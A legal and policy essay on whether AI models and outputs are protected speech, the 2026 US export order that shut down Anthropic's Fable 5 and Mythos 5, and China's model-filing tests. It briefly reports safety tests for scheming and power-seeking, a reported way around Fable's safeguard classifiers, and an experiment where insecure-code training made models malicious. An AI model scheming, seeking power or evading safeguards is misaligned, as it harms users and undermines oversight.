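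Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have argued that the First Amendment can also protect AI output for the sake of the people who receive it. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. Americans were entitled to receive this material whatever rights its foreign authors had. Volokh adds that readers are likewise entitled to receive the works of dead authors. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) relies on the right to receive speech and on the developer's editorial control over training data, goals and guardrails. At a panel on Capitol Hill, he said he deliberately put the companies' rights third, after those of listeners and of people who use a model as a tool for speech (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026).

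Mark and Scher answer the argument from readers' rights by saying that the crash of a falling tree does not become speech when somebody hears it. The comparison is poor because people ask a chatbot questions in English and understand the answers. A better objection is that a court that recognises a reader's right must still decide how much information the state may withhold. A rule that blocks answers about enhancing pathogens withholds very little of what most readers want. A refusal to release the model withholds its answers on every subject, so the argument from readers' rights is stronger against a licence than against a filter.

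### What courts have said about chatbots

The first prominent ruling came in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters. A mother sued after her teenage son, who had been talking to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case on that ground. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" count as speech.

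Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", though some accounts, such as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), made the ruling sound final. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, emphasises the qualifier "at this stage". Conway also let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", as the Free Speech Center reports, so she gave some support to both sides of the academic argument. FIRE, a free-speech group, objected in a brief that the ruling broke with a tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. The parties settled before any appeals court decided the question, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026).

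The same question has come up in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Both cases concern damages after a death. A ruling that chatbot output is speech would not necessarily defeat such claims, and a judge who ruled that it is not speech would do so without having a licensing requirement to consider.

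Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026)). The judge treated the summary as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The case has since reached the Ninth Circuit. Because it concerns what a company must disclose about its product, it may have little bearing on whether the state can restrict a model's output.

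A Minnesota law is closer to a control on outputs. It forbids companies to let users generate realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photograph did not. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it, but he did not decide the First Amendment question (MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026)). He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. The governor had signed the law in May, and Frank wrote that a company that really feared such harm would have acted sooner (quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026)). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals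 Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so neither side can cite it as authority on whether generated images are speech.

### A safety test made of text

Mark and Scher think a release licence would be an administrative prior restraint, however the argument over weights ends. They advise legislators to assume that courts will protect models strongly, and so to write clear standards and the *Freedman* safeguards into the licence. If judges consider the licence content-neutral, they think it can do without these, although *Thomas*, the case about park permits, still required clear standards.

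Defenders of safety tests want to call them content-neutral because the tests measure conduct, such as scheming against the developer, seeking power or helping to make weapons, rather than the model's opinions. They contrast this with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests.

They acknowledge a difficulty with how such a test works. An examiner asks the model questions on a subject such as making a virus more transmissible, and a person or another model marks how much the answers would help. The model passes or fails based on the content of its answers on a chosen subject, which is the usual mark of a content-based rule. An agency could test for criticism of the government in the same way by changing the questions and the marking guide.

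A rule is not necessarily content-based just because officials must read a text to enforce it. In 2022 the Supreme Court treated a city's restriction on signs advertising things located elsewhere as content-neutral, although an inspector had to read a sign to know whether the restriction applied. But that inspector was checking a location, while the examiner of an AI model is looking for forbidden knowledge. Mark and Scher see a "legitimate chance" that a court would find mandatory safety tests content-based.

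A test can also have side effects, because developers retrain a model to pass it and nobody fully understands what else the retraining changes. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved maliciously in conversations unrelated to code. They also cite evidence that safety training can worsen a model's political bias. A narrow test might therefore change what a model says about politics without any official intending it, much as Hollywood's rules about morals seem to have changed the politics of its films.

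If a court applied strict scrutiny, Mark and Scher think a licence could survive if it defined the hazards precisely. They suggest borrowing definitions from AI companies' safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to support the government's compelling interest. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring it to show that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

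*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* probably helps advocates of licensing less than they hope with open-weight release. The Court stressed that the material-support law covered work coordinated with listed terrorist groups and left people free to speak independently. A developer who publishes weights makes them available to everyone without coordinating with any such group. The case therefore better supports a ban on supplying a model to a terrorist group than a ban on releasing it to the public.

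The government's task would be much easier under intermediate scrutiny, since courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests. Mark and Scher also cite a 2008 decision in which a judge rejected a free-speech challenge from an engineer charged with exporting nuclear simulation software.

### Two rules compared

Suppose one rule bars the release of any model that gives usable help with a biological weapon, and another bars any model that criticises the government. The Lawfare essay on SB 1047 discusses close equivalents of both. The other rows of the table show what each writer's reasoning implies for these two rules.

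| Theory | Usable help with a biological weapon | Criticism of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are instructions to a machine (Rozenshtein) | Lawful, because the rule concerns what the weights make a computer do | The weights are still not speech, but users can object that the rule restricts what they may read and write |
| Outputs have no speaker (Lawfare) | Lawful under intermediate scrutiny | Unlawful |
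| A language model is curated speech (Paradis) | Strict scrutiny; a narrow ban on dangerous instructions could survive, but withholding a whole model is harder to defend | Unlawful |
| Readers have a right to receive outputs (Barthold) | The state must justify what it withholds, including the model's harmless answers | Unlawful |
| A release licence is an administrative prior restraint (Mark and Scher) | Probably lawful, given proper safeguards | Unlawful |

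In their Lawfare essay, Salib and his co-authors imagine a safety test in which experts try to get a model to design a new biological weapon. If the experts succeed, the model fails the test, and the developer may have to shelve it, because in 2024 there was no reliable way to stop users from getting round a model's safeguards. Salib and his co-authors think this requirement would be constitutional even if it kept frontier models off the market for some time. They compare it to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though protesters cannot burn effigies until it rains. They would object if officials rejected safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet.

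The argument about speech matters little for the second rule, an openly political licence, because a challenger could attack it under any of the theories. It matters more for a rule between the two, such as one refusing models that give "dangerously misleading" medical advice. A court that saw the model as a tool might accept that the state was protecting public health, while one that agreed with Paradis or Barthold would ask why officials should decide which medical opinions people may read.

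Whether release counts as expression matters most when officials give a safety reason for a political decision. Suppose an agency holds up a model for eight months, citing biological risk, but its real reason is that its officials dislike what the model says about the president. If release counts as expression, the developer can demand a decision by a fixed date and make the agency prove the danger. Otherwise, the developer probably has to prove the political motive. RCTV did so against Venezuela, but the president had announced his motive on television, which few presidents do. *Vullo* would still help, because it bars officials from using any regulatory power to punish speech. But the developer would need evidence, and would have to sue an agency whose approval it will want again. The theory that models are not speech is therefore the least useful against drift into political censorship,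 though the scholars who hold it oppose such censorship too.

### Does a licence for training avoid the problem?

Training a model does not publish anything. A regulator deciding whether to permit a training run would review chips, security plans and the developer's promises, because there would be no outputs to read yet. Such a permit looks rather like the building permits that *Lakewood* exempted from the safeguards for expression, and on Rozenshtein's view of weights it should raise hardly any First Amendment question.

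Other theories apply the First Amendment to training. Mark and Scher warn that if the amendment protects AI, an outright ban on development might come close to a classic prior restraint, while a licence with clear standards would be safer. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to a limit on a model's size, as he would to a law about the resolution of images. When xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against algorithmic discrimination, it called developing a model an "expressive act" (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). It also said the law would force it to alter the training and outputs of its chatbot, Grok, to suit the state (Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026)). These are a company's allegations, not a court's findings, and they are more persuasive about fine-tuning, when a developer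 shapes a model's manner and views, than about the decision to start a large training run.

At the Capitol Hill panel, Barthold offered a closer comparison, taxes on a newspaper's ink and paper. The Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's ink and paper tax in 1983 without finding that the state meant to censor anyone. The tax singled out the press, and only a few large papers paid it because the first $100,000 of ink and paper each year was exempt. Newspapers still have to pay general taxes and obey general labour laws, and a licence for every very large computation, whether it forecasts weather or trains a chatbot, would resemble those laws. A licence required only for language models above a threshold that a handful of companies reach would be more like the ink tax, provided that a court was willing to treat the companies as something like a press.

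The English law of 1662 also restricted the means of production by capping the number of master printers, but its licensers could read each book too, so they did not have to depend on choosing reliable printers. An official who licenses training cannot refuse a license because of the model's answers, since the model does not exist yet. The official has to judge the applicant, and from the second application on can do so by looking at the applicant's earlier model, just as the mayor in *Lakewood* could judge a newspaper by its past issues.

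## What happened when the United States withdrew a frontier model and then approved it?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement after eighteen days, before any court had decided whether hosted access to a model is speech, or even whether it is an export.

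### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the think tank Center for American Progress, writes in his article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the process leading to the order began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

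*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the official text of Trump's order, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials.

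The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does. A developer that followed every step could wait much longer than a month to release its model publicly. According to a critic in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days for the first stage. The critic thought the order was already "teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime" and objected to classifying the details.

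Section 3(c) provides that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use the section as a source of licensing power, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them, which Trump expressly preserved in section 5. He also ruled out any enforceable rights under the order, so a company could not sue if its review exceeded the 30-day limit. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that the courts would immediately block any attempt. The Commerce Department did cite a statute for its own order, and the courts had not intervened by the time the department backed down.

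### From launch to shutdown in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strict safeguard classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block or reroute requests in a hazardous field. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way around one of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

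At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes a copy. Anthropic had to apply for a licence, "until further notice", before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but did not say why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

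Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could obey Lutnick only by disabling both models for all its customers, including Americans, whom he had not told it to cut off. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious way around Fable's safeguards, that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, described the finding as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. The company said it had received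 only verbal evidence from the government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which supports part of Sacks's account.

### How the restriction ended

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and whether other companies' models could do the same things. They also asked what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide.

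Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on 26 June. Anthropic could now supply Mythos to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use the model again. The list covered more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies. Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as finding "significant progress" and saying that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

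In a third letter, on 30 June, Commerce told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fable came back the next day. Commerce had withdrawn the licence requirement rather than granting a licence, so other developers had no licensing decision to study.

Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. The company promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand during testing. It also promised to report serious breaches of its safeguards quickly, set aside computing power for government research and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

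It is not clear which of these promises Lutnick required. He mentioned Anthropic's commitment on future releases immediately before announcing the partial reopening, so it evidently mattered. A regulator that can close a product overnight can ask for more than a repair, though the promises known so far concern security. Lutnick's public explanation was less specific. According to Bove, he wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean better filters or many other things.

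### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security can send to tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The bureau can do this in confidence and without first proposing a rule for public comment. The government had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

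Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But his letter covered foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians and Britons, and he did not specify in it which military-intelligence use he feared. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members thought this section might require interagency consultation and public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the letter had not needed one (S&P Global (2026)).

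The essay's main doubt is whether using Fable involves an "export". If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreigner in Ohio, the law may treat this as an export to the foreigner's home country, called a "deemed export". But a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology or its source code. Fable's users send questions and get answers, and never see the weights, the design or the code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

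Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code. A patient engineer can do that, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is slightly unfair to Commerce, because Anthropic itself has warned that foreign competitors are distilling its models. But that risk would justify a rule about mass querying better than a ban on a Canadian lawyer asking for help with a contract.

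Rozenshtein, who had earlier argued that model weights are not speech, found the government's authority at least "facially plausible". Weights are clearly technology, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might be needed to fix the fault. He suggested that a model's answers could also be controlled technology if they contained the information needed to build a cyberweapon. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick had restricted the models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein himself saw a reason for doubt in a bill the House had passed in January. It would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered such use.

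If remote use is an export, Commerce can shut down almost any hosted model by sending a letter, since nearly all of them have foreign users. Congress wrote the law to control what leaves the country, but in June Commerce used it to keep a product from Americans at home. Commerce did this in an afternoon, whereas councils took years to stretch Parliament's law on flammable film in a similar way.

### A request to OpenAI

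While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

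OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it opened a preview to partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The company had accepted the arrangement as the best route to a wide release within weeks.

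The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company "the green light". A White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that Trump's executive order barred mandatory licensing, but that overstates section 3(c).

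For eighteen days Anthropic had been legally required to have a licence, with penalties for breach, but OpenAI was never under such a requirement. If OpenAI nonetheless needed official consent in practice to release its model, that was de facto licensing. *Bantam Books*, the case about the Rhode Island morality commission, and *Vullo*, about the New York insurance regulator, suggest that it matters whether officials could have punished OpenAI for refusing. Neither White House office issues licences, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI. But OpenAI had just seen another department take a competitor's best model off the market after that competitor reportedly refused a request to withdraw it.

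Kessler gave later developers a plainer warning at the House hearing in July. When a member asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Because Kessler administers export licences, companies will probably not regard the review as optional.

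### An unpublished framework and a public accord

The executive order's 60 days ended at the beginning of August. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework on time but did not publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release, arguing that Congress needed to see it while considering its own legislation. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

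There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. It may describe how to attack computer systems, and developers could train their models to pass it. Those reasons do not justify keeping secret how long a review lasts, who decides, or how a developer can object. Even the press licensers of 1662 worked under a published statute, though its wording was broad.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with four commitments but no deadlines. Deadlines followed on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will also aim to have an independent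 board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In June officials had worried about what people might do with a model, whereas this commitment concerns what a model might do by itself. The government's concerns have widened in six months, though they are still about security, not opinions. The accord does not require an auditor's approval before release, but that approval could become a requirement in practice, as the British film board's certificate did.

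### The defence of the June order

Three days after Fable's public launch, the government had a report that people could get round the safeguards on the model, which was very capable at hacking. If the report was as serious as Sacks said, waiting for a hearing would have left the model available to attackers. Commerce could also undo the order, because Fable was a hosted model that Anthropic could switch off within hours and on again within a day.

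The restriction lasted eighteen days, less than half as long as New Zealand's interim ban on *Into the River*. It also ended after a repair, at least by Anthropic's account. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Conner, one of the administration's harshest critics, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

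The strength of this defence depends on how dangerous the reported technique was. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including competitors' models that stayed on the market throughout, could produce the same results. If so, attackers could have got the same help elsewhere, and the shutdown prevented almost no harm. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, and the government has not published contrary evidence. Officials may have feared that someone would soon extend the technique to do something worse. That would be a reasonable fear about a new model, but Lutnick did not mention it in his letter.

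Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. If CAISI did assess the risk before 12 June, publishing even a summary would answer many of the critics.

### The criticism

Conner argues that the export order, the restricted preview and the secret framework, though none is a licensing system by itself, together form one without explicit authority from Congress. They let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He worries most about favouritism. A president could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while allowing the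 release of a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. He could also secretly demand changes to a model's answers. These cases are hypothetical, but Conner argues that under the present arrangements the public might never find out if they happened.

Critics closer to the technology industry focus on uncertainty. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) describes the end of the Fable dispute as a negotiated settlement by private letter, which left no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. It warns that companies may share less about weaknesses in their models if doing so can lead to a recall.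 That would defeat the purpose of a safety licence, because regulators learn about many faults only from the companies and their partners.

Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, argues in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the government's power to withdraw and approve the model needed governing more than the model did. Krikorian asks for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks.

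Anthropic is more willing than some of its defenders to accept licensing in principle. On the day of the shutdown, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. Members of both parties made similar complaints at the July hearing. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making policy by private letter, and a Texas Republican, Keith Self, asked about the bureau's own policies. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

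"Licensing" probably describes the last weeks of June better than the months since. The six companies have agreed to audits and board meetings, and there is no public record so far of a second export order against a model. But nobody yet knows what would happen if a developer declined the review and released its model anyway, and the system would be voluntary if officials did nothing.

### The customer that sued

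Anthropic never challenged the export order in court. It had good reasons to negotiate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had models it wanted to sell again. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

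Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. It also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary federal statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

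Commerce lifted the requirement a week after Legion sued. No reported ruling has settled whether the order was lawful, so the department keeps the power it used. The government could argue that the case no longer matters, as the Amsterdam court held in the bird flu case. Legion could reply, citing Kessler's testimony, that Commerce might impose the requirement again at any time.

### The separate blacklisting case

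Anthropic did sue over an earlier action by the Pentagon. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. This dispute was about what the government would buy and on what terms, and it involved different officials and different law from the June order. Neither action stopped anyone else in the United States from using Claude.

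On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the blacklisting was illegal. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government (NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She ruled that this violated the First Amendment, and that blacklisting the company before it could respond violated its right to due process. Lin did not believe that officials thought Anthropic was dangerous. Just before the designation, the Pentagon had been pursuing a contract with the company, and Hegseth had suggested using a law that would have treated it as essential to national security (Tech Brew's *Anthropic fought the US government and won*). Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump had no authority to order the ban across all agencies. A second case, about a different rule, was still pending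 before the federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin's ruling decides nothing about the export order, but it shows why proving a retaliatory motive for that order would be difficult. Lin could draw on months of public insults, including a post in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth also celebrated the export order, but he had not issued it. Lutnick's letter contained no insults and no reasons, so a developer who suspected retaliation would have little to show a judge. Critics regard the lack of reasons as the order's main defect, but it would also help protect the order in court.

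### The June order and the safeguards for film

A film board in the United States must have clear standards and follow the procedure in *Freedman*. Commerce may not have needed either, because a court might find that hosted access is not expression, or might give the government more room in a real security emergency. The closest precedent, the *Bernstein* litigation over encryption software, left no binding answer. An order could therefore be lawful without any of the safeguards in the table.

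| Safeguard required of a film board | The order of 12 June | What the public record cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards, set in advance | Absent. Lutnick stated no threshold for imposing or lifting the requirement | Whether officials applied an unpublished test, and whether they tested competing models against it |
| The government must prove its case | Absent. Anthropic had to apply for a licence or negotiate, and says it received only verbal evidence | What evidence officials had, and what CAISI had concluded before 12 June |
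| A short, fixed time in which to grant the licence or go to court | Absent. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Commerce never went to court | Whether Anthropic applied for a licence, and how long a decision would have taken |
| Until a judge rules, only a brief restraint that preserves the status quo | Partly met at most. The restraint lasted 18 days but had no fixed end, and it removed models already on the market | Whether officials considered a narrower order, and how much time they had given Anthropic to fix the fault |
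| A prompt final decision by a court | Absent. Commerce arranged no court review, and it lifted the requirement a week after a customer sued | Whether the order would have survived a ruling on its legality |

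## Do AI approval systems end up controlling what models may say?

Some AI approval systems control what models may say, but none has clearly begun with a narrower purpose and expanded into that role. China's system has controlled political content since it began in 2023. India's government demanded the power to approve AI models a week after a minister complained about a chatbot's answer about the prime minister, then dropped the demand. The American review of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 was about hacking, and early measurements after the review showed little change in which contentious requests the model refused.

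### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and universities that only develop models or use them internally. The exemption was a change from the April draft, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead*. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property and privacy.

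In China, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots, must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, requires the provider to test its model or hire someone to do it, and to submit the results when it files. If the provider does its own testing, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality must sign the report. Officials can suspend a service in serious cases or if the provider refuses to correct a fault.

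Developers had completed filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of approved services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions that call a filed model had registered locally. Completed filings had totaled 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The notice does not give the number of applicants who failed or gave up, so the growth shows that developers can get approval but not how strict officials are.

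The test now comes from a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China brought into force on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, of which 17 (55 per cent) come under "socialist core values" or discrimination. These also get more of the test questions.

| Group of risks | Risks listed | Minimum test questions for the group |
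|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 |

The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions. The standard allocates 1,130 of them, and the provider chooses how to distribute the rest. Of the allocated questions, 850 (75 per cent) concern political or social content, though some of these are only loosely political. The first group includes pornography and the promotion of terrorism, which many democracies also restrict, and the second includes age discrimination. But the first group also includes harm to the "national image", which could cover almost any criticism of the government.

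To pass, at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The recommended assessment method also tests refusals. The provider draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse and 300 from a bank of questions it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics and has to make it talk about the political system in an acceptable way.

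The controls begin before training. If more than 5 per cent of a sample from a data source is "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider may not use that source. Providers should also update their list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords every week and their question banks every month. Within days, an official could therefore change what models may say without anyone amending the Measures.

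The list of 31 risks does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, although its catch-all entries for illegal content and danger to people's health might cover some dangerous answers. The 2024 requirements included a general caution to providers about models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but they set no test questions or pass rate for these dangers. The 2025 standard dropped the chapter that contained the caution.

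China's AI approval system has controlled content from the start. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* describes the Measures as particularly concerned with the safety and security of content. The 2025 standard lists essentially the same risks as in 2024, but the range of products has grown. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that recent filings include models that run on phones and a service that imitates human company, and that separate rules for human-like services came into force in July 2026. It also reports that regulators dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI.

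Officials may not apply the pass rates as strictly as they are written. The standard presents its list of risks and its assessment methods "for reference". The English translation's editors, at Georgetown University, think it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so often.

### India's two-week permission rule

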